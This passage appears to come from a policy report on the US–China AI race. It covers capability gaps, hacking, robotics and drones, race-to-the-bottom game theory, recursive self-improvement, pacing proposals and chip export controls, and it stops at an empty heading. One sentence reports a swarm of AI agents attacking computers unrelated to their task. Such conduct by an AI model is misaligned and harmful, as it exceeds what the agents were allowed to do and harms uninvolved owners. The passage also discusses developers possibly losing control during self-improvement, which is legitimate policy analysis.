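| Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, SCSP | Mid-2026 | 5 points, or about 4 months |
| Open and closed models, Britain's AI Security Institute | 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Average for Chinese models, Just Security | Since 2023 | About 7 months |
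| Possible gap after the crackdown, Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. The gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model is released and grows again with the next American release, so measuring it in January 2025, the month R1 came out, made China look closer than usual. The British estimate also compares open models with closed ones, and some of China's best models are closed.

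The measured gap also depends on the test. On Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, the leading American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in 2026, but voters may not notice a difference that shows up in a long hacking task. Kimi K3 was much closer to the best closed models in investment research than in hacking. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI used to find weaknesses in cryptography.

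Chinese models trail American ones by a reasonable estimate of four to seven months in general ability in late 2026, and by more in hacking. This estimate does not show how fast China could advance alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that Chinese models owe part of their ability to American chips and the outputs of American models, so the gap depends partly on how quickly American developers advance and how well they protect their work.

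### What a few months are worth

In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) thinks the American lead is already too short, because an adversary can copy a commercial model before the Pentagon has finished building it into its systems. He proposes that the government pay developers to give the armed forces first use of important new models, and that the Pentagon use that time to tune them on fresh data from the places where it expects to fight.

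The second half of this plan is more convincing than the first. An executive order already provides for government access up to 30 days before release, but ChatGPT took nearly nine months to reach GenAI.mil. If testing is that slow, an exclusive period of a month or two will be over before most soldiers can use the model. Data from a particular theatre is much harder for a rival to copy.

The PLA doesn't always use China's best models either. The laboratory that requested DeepSeek-70B wanted a model much smaller than R1, so a three-month delay at the Chinese frontier would have made no difference to it. The same goes for most of the translation, summarising and document writing in the PLA's requests, which a model from last spring does nearly as well as one from this autumn. The PLA will probably lose more time to connecting its databases and training its officers than to such a delay.

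Hacking is different, because a small improvement can decide whether an attack works at all. Only about four months separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into Britain's hardest test network, from GPT-6.2 Astra, which got in every time. A country four months behind would have had no model that could do this, while its rival could have broken into similar networks and left a way back in. For an intelligence service that can start using a model on the day it arrives, those months could be very valuable, even if they made little difference to the rest of the army.

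## Factories, robots and drones

Hacking suits a language model because the whole job happens inside computers. A lead in such models has so far helped a country much less with making and moving physical things. The United States has the best models, but China installs nine times as many factory robots. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, generalises from differences like these in *The Myth of the AI Race*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs article. He thinks the competition is splitting into several contests, over the best models, computing infrastructure, the technologies other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. He argues that an edge in one "does not automatically translate" into an edge in the others, so the United States might stay ahead in AI services while China gains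 ground in putting AI into machines. He calls this result an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". He and Jim Mitre had made a similar case in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which counted at least five separate races.

Kahl shows that a country can lead in models while trailing in machines. This may be because skill with language is of little use to a robot, or because it is very useful, but only to a country that has enough robots. If the second reason is right, a better model would help China's factories more than America's.

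### Nine times as many robots

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives these figures for 2025:

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 354,000 |
| United States | almost 38,500 |
| Japan | 36,219 |
| South Korea | 30,000 |
| Germany | under 25,000 |

China accounted for 59 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. It has about four times as many people as the United States, so it installed a little over twice as many robots per person. China's electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries took 72 per cent of the robots installed there, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of the country's installations, up from 30 per cent in 2020.

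These numbers measure manufacturing more than AI. A typical factory robot repeats a movement that an engineer has programmed, and in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, the federation expects wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots to take another five to ten years. China's lead in robots is therefore not yet a lead in intelligent robots, though its government hopes to turn it into one. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) reports that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world.

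### Cheap drones over Ukraine and the Gulf

Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that the United States once had long leads in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. He thinks it will have no similar lead in drones or AI, because any army can soon get tools like those the Pentagon uses. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart. How well each side used its weapons therefore mattered more than who had the newest ones.

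Small military drones use technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. The Pentagon doesn't want to depend on a Chinese supplier, so it pays far more for American drones, many of which still contain Chinese parts. In 2023 it launched the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but the programme produced only hundreds. The department has now committed over $1 billion to make 340,000 drones by 2027.

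The 2026 war with Iran showed that cheap weapons can hurt a richer opponent. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones and destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. It still controlled the Strait of Hormuz when Scharre wrote his essay in June. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot costs over a hundred times as much as the drone.

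That ratio exaggerates the problem, because a defender should also count the value of what the drone would have hit. A $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a $300 million radar plane. Running out of missiles is a more serious problem, and the United States used roughly half its Patriots in the war. Cheaper interceptors may help with both problems. The Merops costs about $15,000, less than a $35,000 Shahed, although some recent estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000. An essay from the Hoover Institution warns that people often overestimate new weapons. Artillery broke the walls of medieval castles, but engineers then designed fortifications to withstand it.

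The war is stronger evidence about mass production than about AI. According to Scharre, the American military used AI to rank targets and plan strikes, probably the first significant use of language models in battle. But most drones still have a human pilot or follow a preset route. Iran did damage with large numbers of simple weapons, and better models did not make up for a shortage of interceptors. The war does not show how the United States would have done without the models.

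Many Ukrainian drones carry narrow AI that can steer them over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* puts the cost of a module that does this at $150 to $620, which even a poor army can afford. But the article suggests that power could return to the superpowers once drones run language models. That would require fitting a much more capable model into a small aircraft.

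### Movement, memory and mass production

A model can read a thousand descriptions of picking up a cup without learning how hard to grip it or how far to turn each joint. Photographs don't supply all of this information either. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that two images can look alike and still require different movements, because the cameras or the robot arms differ. Developers usually teach a model how images relate to movements with recordings of robots at work, which are much scarcer than text.

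Weight, power and memory also limit which models a robot can run on board. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that a brilliant model in a Virginia data centre is irrelevant if it can't run on the hardware in the field. Ships, aircraft and forward bases may have no connection to a data centre during a battle.

Suppose a drone's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 100 gigabytes a second. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits. But with a standard model, the computer has to read all the parameters to produce each token, which takes at least 0.135 seconds. If the model needs 50 tokens to describe a movement, it takes almost 7 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 135 metres. A model with 0.8 billion parameters takes only 0.2 seconds, during which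 the drone covers 4 metres. Engineers can speed up both models by having them output a movement directly instead of writing it out, but the larger one will still be slower.

Dotterrer adds that each new model must be adapted to field hardware again, while rivals are catching up. The Pentagon has told its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, but ChatGPT took far longer to reach GenAI.mil, even for ordinary office work.

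The remaining limit is manufacturing capacity. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that mass commercial markets increasingly drive military strength, and that the United States has fallen far behind China in robots, drones and other goods sold in those markets. A language model can help an engineer design a drone, but someone still has to make the motors and batteries. A government can expand production if it tries hard enough. Scharre recalls that the American military fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half after the defence secretary made them a priority in 2007.

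### The factory as a source of data

China's factories could also help it make better AI. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) describes two processes that feed each other. In the digital loop, Chinese companies release open-weight models, other developers improve or adapt them, and the results attract more users. People had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025. In the physical loop, factories use small versions of these models, collect data from their machines, and train better versions on it.

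The loops are linked because a factory rarely needs the best model. To find faulty parts, it can fine-tune a small vision model on pictures from its own production line and run it on a cheap computer beside the line. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Restrictions on the most advanced chips do little to hinder this use of small models.

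The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how large its effect is. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection of video cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year. Pictures of one factory's products may be of little use in another, as Project Maven found with drone video from different places, and a robot hand can't learn to grip from them. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Having many factories gives China more places to collect data, but someone still has to record the right data and combine it.

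Some of the most useful data is also available outside China. AgiBot and Fourier, two Chinese robot companies, have published training datasets that foreign laboratories can use.

### Robots that start from a language model

Robot data is scarce, so developers now look for ways to use less of it. They start with a vision-language model, which has learned from huge numbers of images and texts, add a part that outputs movements, and train the whole system on recordings of robots. The result is a vision-language-action model. If the initial training helps, skill with words and pictures carries over to movement.

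Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, measured this with Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They gave two versions the same robot training, but one began with the pretrained parameters and the other without them. These are the success rates in simulation, in per cent:

| Tasks | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
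| Long tabletop jobs with one arm | 66.6 | 92.4 |
| Picking up and stacking objects | 19.4 | 45.8 |
| Household jobs with a humanoid robot | 20.3 | 49.5 |

Pretraining raised success rates by 26 to 29 percentage points and more than doubled them on the two harder sets of tasks, though the humanoid still failed half the time. The gains are strong evidence that language models and robots have something in common.

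Whether a better general model makes a better robot controller is less clear, and it matters more for the value of a lead. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same method to build robot controllers from many open models. Pretraining always helped, but a model's scores on general tests poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. Kosmos-2, an older model, beat the more capable Qwen2.5-VL in some settings. The weak point was the part that processes images, which had learned to help answer questions rather than guide precise movements.

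*StarVLA-α* (2026) found a closer connection. Its robot controllers generally improved as the developers moved from Florence-2, an older Microsoft model, to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5. Most of these models come from one family, so the improvement may reflect Alibaba's progress in image processing more than in general ability. Neither comparison shows whether the lead of the best closed American models would carry over to robots.

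Robot data still makes a large difference. In *UniWAM* (2026), pretraining on robot recordings raised average success from 46 to 68 per cent, and adding questions about images did not raise the average further. Combining the questions with recordings of both robots and people gave the best result. In *CogACT2* (2026), pretraining on actions added 35 percentage points when a robot trained in tidy scenes was tested in randomly altered ones.

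Yi and colleagues got a general model with 27 billion parameters to move a real robot arm without any robot training. They marked the picture from a camera on the arm's wrist with the directions in which the gripper could move, and told the model how far away the nearest surface was. The model wrote each movement as text, giving a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation and how far to open the gripper. Ordinary software turned the text into commands for the joints.

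The model averaged a 79 per cent success rate across six simple tasks, such as closing a laptop and putting a banana on a plate. π0.5, a specialised robot model, averaged 44 per cent after 10 demonstrations of each task, 76 per cent after 30 and 97 per cent after 50. The general model therefore saved the researchers about 30 demonstrations per task. It usually failed at harder tasks, such as folding a T-shirt or hanging a cup on a peg.

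Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion parameters on robot recordings, and it was competitive with several specialised robot models. In the drone example, only this model runs fast enough on the drone's computer to be useful. A large general model can reduce the amount of robot data needed, but the small models that fit on a drone probably still need plenty.

Most of these results don't depend on having the world's best model. Lin and colleagues got their large gain from a model that anyone can download. A Chinese robot maker can start from the same model, and it is closer to the factories that would buy its robots.

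### Who makes money from the best model?

A developer could also make money from its lead and spend it on chips, factories or research. This depends on how much more customers will pay for the best model than for one that is good enough. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored the same on an index of general ability by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. According to Luong, GPT-5.2 cost $4.81 per million tokens and Kimi cost $1.20.

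A business that used a billion tokens a month would have paid $4,810 for GPT-5.2 or $1,200 for Kimi. If GPT-5.2 were worth $2,000 a month more than Kimi to that business, OpenAI could charge up to $3,200 before switching made sense. The price of the cheaper model therefore limits what the leader can earn, and each improvement in open models lowers that limit or extends it to more kinds of work. Airbnb already uses Qwen for customer service.

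Not all customers have moved to the cheapest model, though. American models received 93 per cent of visits to the leading language-model websites in August 2025, according to a RAND study that Luong cites. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million. These figures leave out companies that run open models on their own computers, and a visit may bring in no money. But the figures suggest that habit, trust and convenient software protect a leader even when a rival's model is as good. Luong notes that businesses may also avoid Chinese models for political and security reasons.

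CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) leaves open how much of the market "good enough" AI will take. It finds that a few companies already hold much of the market for both models and the computing they run on, and that deals between suppliers and customers could concentrate it further. Chip companies have a clearer route to profit than model developers, because every developer needs chips, regardless of who has the best model at the time.

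Price competition helps a government that wants many firms to use AI, and it fits Ding's view that a country gains most by spreading a technology widely. A dominant developer would earn more and could pay for larger training runs, but CNAS warns that such a developer might become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other American companies were selling something similar. If one supplier had been far ahead, the Pentagon would have had to accept that supplier's terms or use a worse model.

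## What transferability does to an AI race

A developer far ahead of everyone else could set terms for its customers and could also work slowly. The leading developers of 2026 have competitors a few months behind them, so each has to decide how much time it can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. The decision depends partly on what the winner gets. A government that expects the loser to fall behind in spying, weapons and industry as well as chatbots has a much stronger reason to cut safety work short than a firm that would lose only the chatbot market and could try again next year.

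### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this pressure into a simple game. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and three quantities describe each team:

- Capability, c, is its skill at building AI, which the model sets at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precautions it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
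- Enmity, e, is how much it minds a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

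Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so the gamble is worth s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will hold back as long as the gamble is worth no more than losing, which means that

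s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes all the precautions it can without losing first place. Its safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

Say team A has a capability of 1.0, team B has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. A can choose a safety level of 0.4 (0.2 ÷ 0.5), which gives it a score of 0.6 (1.0 − 0.4). B could beat that only with a safety level just under 0.2, which would make winning worth just under 0.2 to B. Losing is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so B has no reason to try. The chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If A raised its safety level to 0.6, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to B and losing only 0.3, so B would overtake A.

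### How transfer raises the stakes

The model doesn't distinguish between fields of use, but transferability affects enmity. Enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster. When a lead spreads to more fields, the loser is worse off, so enmity rises.

Suppose there are four equally important fields, such as software, intelligence, weapons and manufacturing, and each one that the winner gains adds 0.25 to enmity. The formula then gives these chances of disaster:

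| Fields the lead carries into | Enmity | Chance of disaster if A leads by 0.2 | Chance of disaster if A leads by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 60% |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent when the lead carries into all four fields, even though neither team's skill has changed. Doubling the lead reduces the risk, but not enough to offset the higher stakes.

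These figures hold only if the winner can keep what it wins. If B could download a model nearly as good as A's a few months later, losing would do B little harm, even if the model was useful in all four fields. The danger comes from a lead that is both transferable and exclusive. It also depends on what the teams believe, because a government that wrongly expects the winner to gain everything will take the same risks as one that is right.

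The paper also finds that more teams and more information can each make disaster more likely. With enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster for two teams is 50 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If everyone knows every team's capability, the chance averages 67 per cent, because teams that discover a close rival cut their precautions. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites similar work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

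The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, and the teams choose their precautions only once. Real developers can change course, see what their rivals do and make agreements.

### When a leader can afford to slow down

In Armstrong's formula, a wider lead never makes the leader less safe. In later models, the effect of a lead depends more on the country that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, so the leader can use its lead to work on safety. But a capable and very hostile laggard may use the technology while it is still behind.

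A leader can also try to secure restraint through a pact like the one described in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the pact because it would be worse off if it broke the agreement. But when being first brings large rewards, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that has nearly caught up presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up the technology, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share. A highly transferable lead increases the rewards of being first and so makes the size of the gap matter more.

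Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Raising the player's own risk had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. A game is very different from decision-making in a defence ministry, but the result is a reason to doubt that danger alone will make a lagging competitor careful.

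*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises over time as research improves, and both firms face danger when the leading firm's capability gets too far above it. When risk is low, and a further condition on how much the firms value the future is met, both race for ever. High risk rules out endless racing. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

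Patience and faster safety research both favour pacing, but racing remains a stable outcome even if safety improves almost as fast as capability possibly can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. It also divides the pressure to race into impatience, harm that falls on others and the contest for the prize. Transferability adds to the pressure from the contest, so firms that would choose pacing when the prize is office software might race when it is military power.

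### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead in coding can't easily supply a navy with sonar recordings or a factory with motors, but it could spread to many fields indirectly if the coding model helps its developer build a better general model. Developers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats RSI as a spectrum, since AI has written code and tuned chips for years. The far end is "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human help. That isn't possible yet but may be getting close.

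Suppose A is four months ahead of B, and a model of a certain quality makes research ten times faster. A reaches that quality first. Over the next four months, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old rate, while B makes four months' progress. B then reaches the same quality and speeds up too. A is now 40 months ahead at the old rate, but B still needs only four months to reach A's current position.

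The same lead in time has therefore become ten times larger in capability. That would matter most in fields such as hacking, where people can use a new model immediately. The calculation assumes that B can't copy A's model and that research doesn't stall for lack of chips or experiments. If research speeds up only a little, or B copies the results, the lead will be worth about the same as before.

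Faster research may also leave less time for safety at each stage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe only while its capability stays within the range its developer knows how to handle. AI systems can help extend that range by doing safety research. But if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, each generation has half as long to do this research before a more capable one arrives.

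### Amodei, Huang and the case for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that this acceleration began around the summer of 2026. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task. He wants to slow the growth of capability, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

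At the end of November, Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) proposed laws including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Parekh (*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

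Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Claude between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, close to the time Amodei wants. In practice the delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

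Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic warns that if China led, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and the best models would make repression possible on a huge scale. In Armstrong's terms, this is an argument for high enmity. This concern also explains why Amodei wants to keep export controls firmly in place while seeking an agreement with China on safety. The United States can give up some speed without losing its lead if China slows down too.

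But slowing a rival could increase both the lead and the enmity between the teams. In the two-team example, A led by 0.2, enmity was 0.5 and A chose a safety level of 0.4. If controls doubled both the lead, to 0.4, and enmity, to 1, A would still choose a safety level of 0.4. Nobody has measured how much controls raise enmity, so the example shows only that a bigger lead does not automatically make the leader more cautious.

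Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November, took the opposite view. In September he advised, "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*). He told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, although weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Rhodium Group says his camp treats self-improvement as one more step in normal progress. It argues that tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance, and that the United States should keep China dependent on American computing.

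Nvidia earns more if developers buy more chips, and Anthropic would benefit from rules that slowed its competitors. These interests don't settle who is right about self-improvement. Huang's camp expects gradual progress, while Amodei assumes in his proposals that a short lead could become much more valuable and that developers might lose control while pursuing it.

Even people who agree that AI will speed up its own development disagree about how to respond. In *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, Croucher (2026) argues that speed and safety then become part of the same strategy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

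Lifland has the stronger argument about time. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the American lead is about four to seven months. To delay by even one year, the United States would have to use up all seven months and gain at least five more through slower Chinese progress or an agreement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is that Washington has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That supports a modest slowdown better than a two-year delay.

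In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the assumption that makes the race seem urgent by asking how a marginal lead in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

### Three plans for using a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. He expected the resulting AI to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with much better technology crushed the Iraqi army. He wanted a government-led project with tight security. He also thought that a lead of a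 year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would leave time for safety work.

His plan needs a favourable answer to all four questions. The lead has to transfer to weapons, armed forces have to adapt and absorb the results before rivals catch up, and security has to keep the models exclusive. The Pentagon's nine-month wait for ChatGPT is a bad sign for the plan, though a much more capable AI might help the military adopt it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also disputes that the race has a finish line. It points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. That was still much longer than the current lead in AI, yet it did not let Washington dominate the Soviet Union.

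In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from a similar fear but expect rivals to act before anyone wins. If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, others can sabotage it, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It also proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces.

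For this kind of deterrence to work, rivals need only believe that a lead might transfer to everything, strongly enough to risk a war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a state might not notice that a rival's research had begun to accelerate. If self-improvement comes in degrees, there is also no obvious point at which to attack. A cyberattack might only delay a developer, which can keep copies of its model in several places. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

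In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), Andrew Lohn argues that better AI has to provide a specific competitive advantage, and that policymakers then need a "theory of victory" explaining how that advantage will succeed against an opponent who resists. He considers eight types of advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and other fields. AI's effect can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive, depending on the use. Lohn expects some decisive advantages but thinks bottlenecks outside AI and opponents' countermeasures will limit their number. A lead may also be too small and too brief to provide many decisive advantages.

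His six categories of theory include dominance, cooperation and denial. Dominance, which he calls the main American approach so far, means that a stronger competitor can impose its will on a weaker one. This requires a lead that transfers to the fields in dispute and lasts long enough to use. Cooperation depends on gains that both sides can share, so it benefits from AI that is useful in many fields and suffers little if rivals get that AI too.

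Denial means stopping an adversary from reaching its goals, for example by withholding chips or protecting trade secrets. It can work even if the leader's armed forces are slow to use AI, because it depends on what the technology would do for the adversary. But it works only for abilities that the adversary can't get from a cheaper or older model, so it is more useful for limiting an adversary's ability to hack than its ability to translate.

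## Export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the limits to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### One input for every use

Most Chinese buyers want AI chips for ordinary business, so Washington needs a reason to restrict sales to all of them. If the same general-purpose model can help a shop, a hacker and a missile designer, and training it takes tens of thousands of chips, then a government can slow all three by limiting the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reasons this way in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, arguing that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support work on weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

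*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a stronger version of this view, in which strategic planners see artificial general intelligence as a single prize that would give the first country to win it a hundred years of dominance. They plan to use export controls and to build more computing power at home and with allies.

If leads stayed in one field, export controls on AI chips would be broad and badly aimed. The same chips can be used in many fields even when the models can't, but narrow military systems need few of them. Project Maven built its first systems for detecting objects in drone video for about $70 million, including labelling. A country could get enough chips for similar work under almost any limits, and the controls would mostly hurt its hospitals, shops and universities.

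The November rule makes one exception that fits this logic. It doesn't require a licence for the recommender systems that online shops and social media use, because the bureau thinks they pose less of a threat. These systems predict what people will click on, which is of little use in designing missiles.

### From the 2022 rules to the H200

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rules of 7 October 2022 covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. The limits on manufacturing equipment matter because Chinese factories struggle to make substitutes for the restricted chips without the best machines.

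Nvidia designed slower chips for China to stay within the limits, which Washington then tightened. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for one of these chips, the H20. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

In December 2025 the United States opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials now consider each application on its merits, whereas before they presumed they would refuse it. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay chips for American customers. For any given chip, it may ship to China at most half the number it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

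The rule measures chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), below the January limit of 21,000.

The relaxed rule applies only to buyers in China and Macau. By default, the bureau still refuses sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of buying H200s for use in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

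### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips abroad could still rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014, before large language models existed.

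The new rule mostly closes the gap. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, but would struggle to use them for one large training run because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly.

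The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports them. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

Other provisions concern foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese designer that can't get advanced manufacturing at home might order it from a foundry abroad. American rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the foundry or the company that packages it can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country to which AI chips can't be exported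 without a licence. Approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security makes the presumption easier to overcome, and *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for it.

Officials released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the label "interim final" let the department skip much of the usual process.

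### Enforcement and the Megaspeed case

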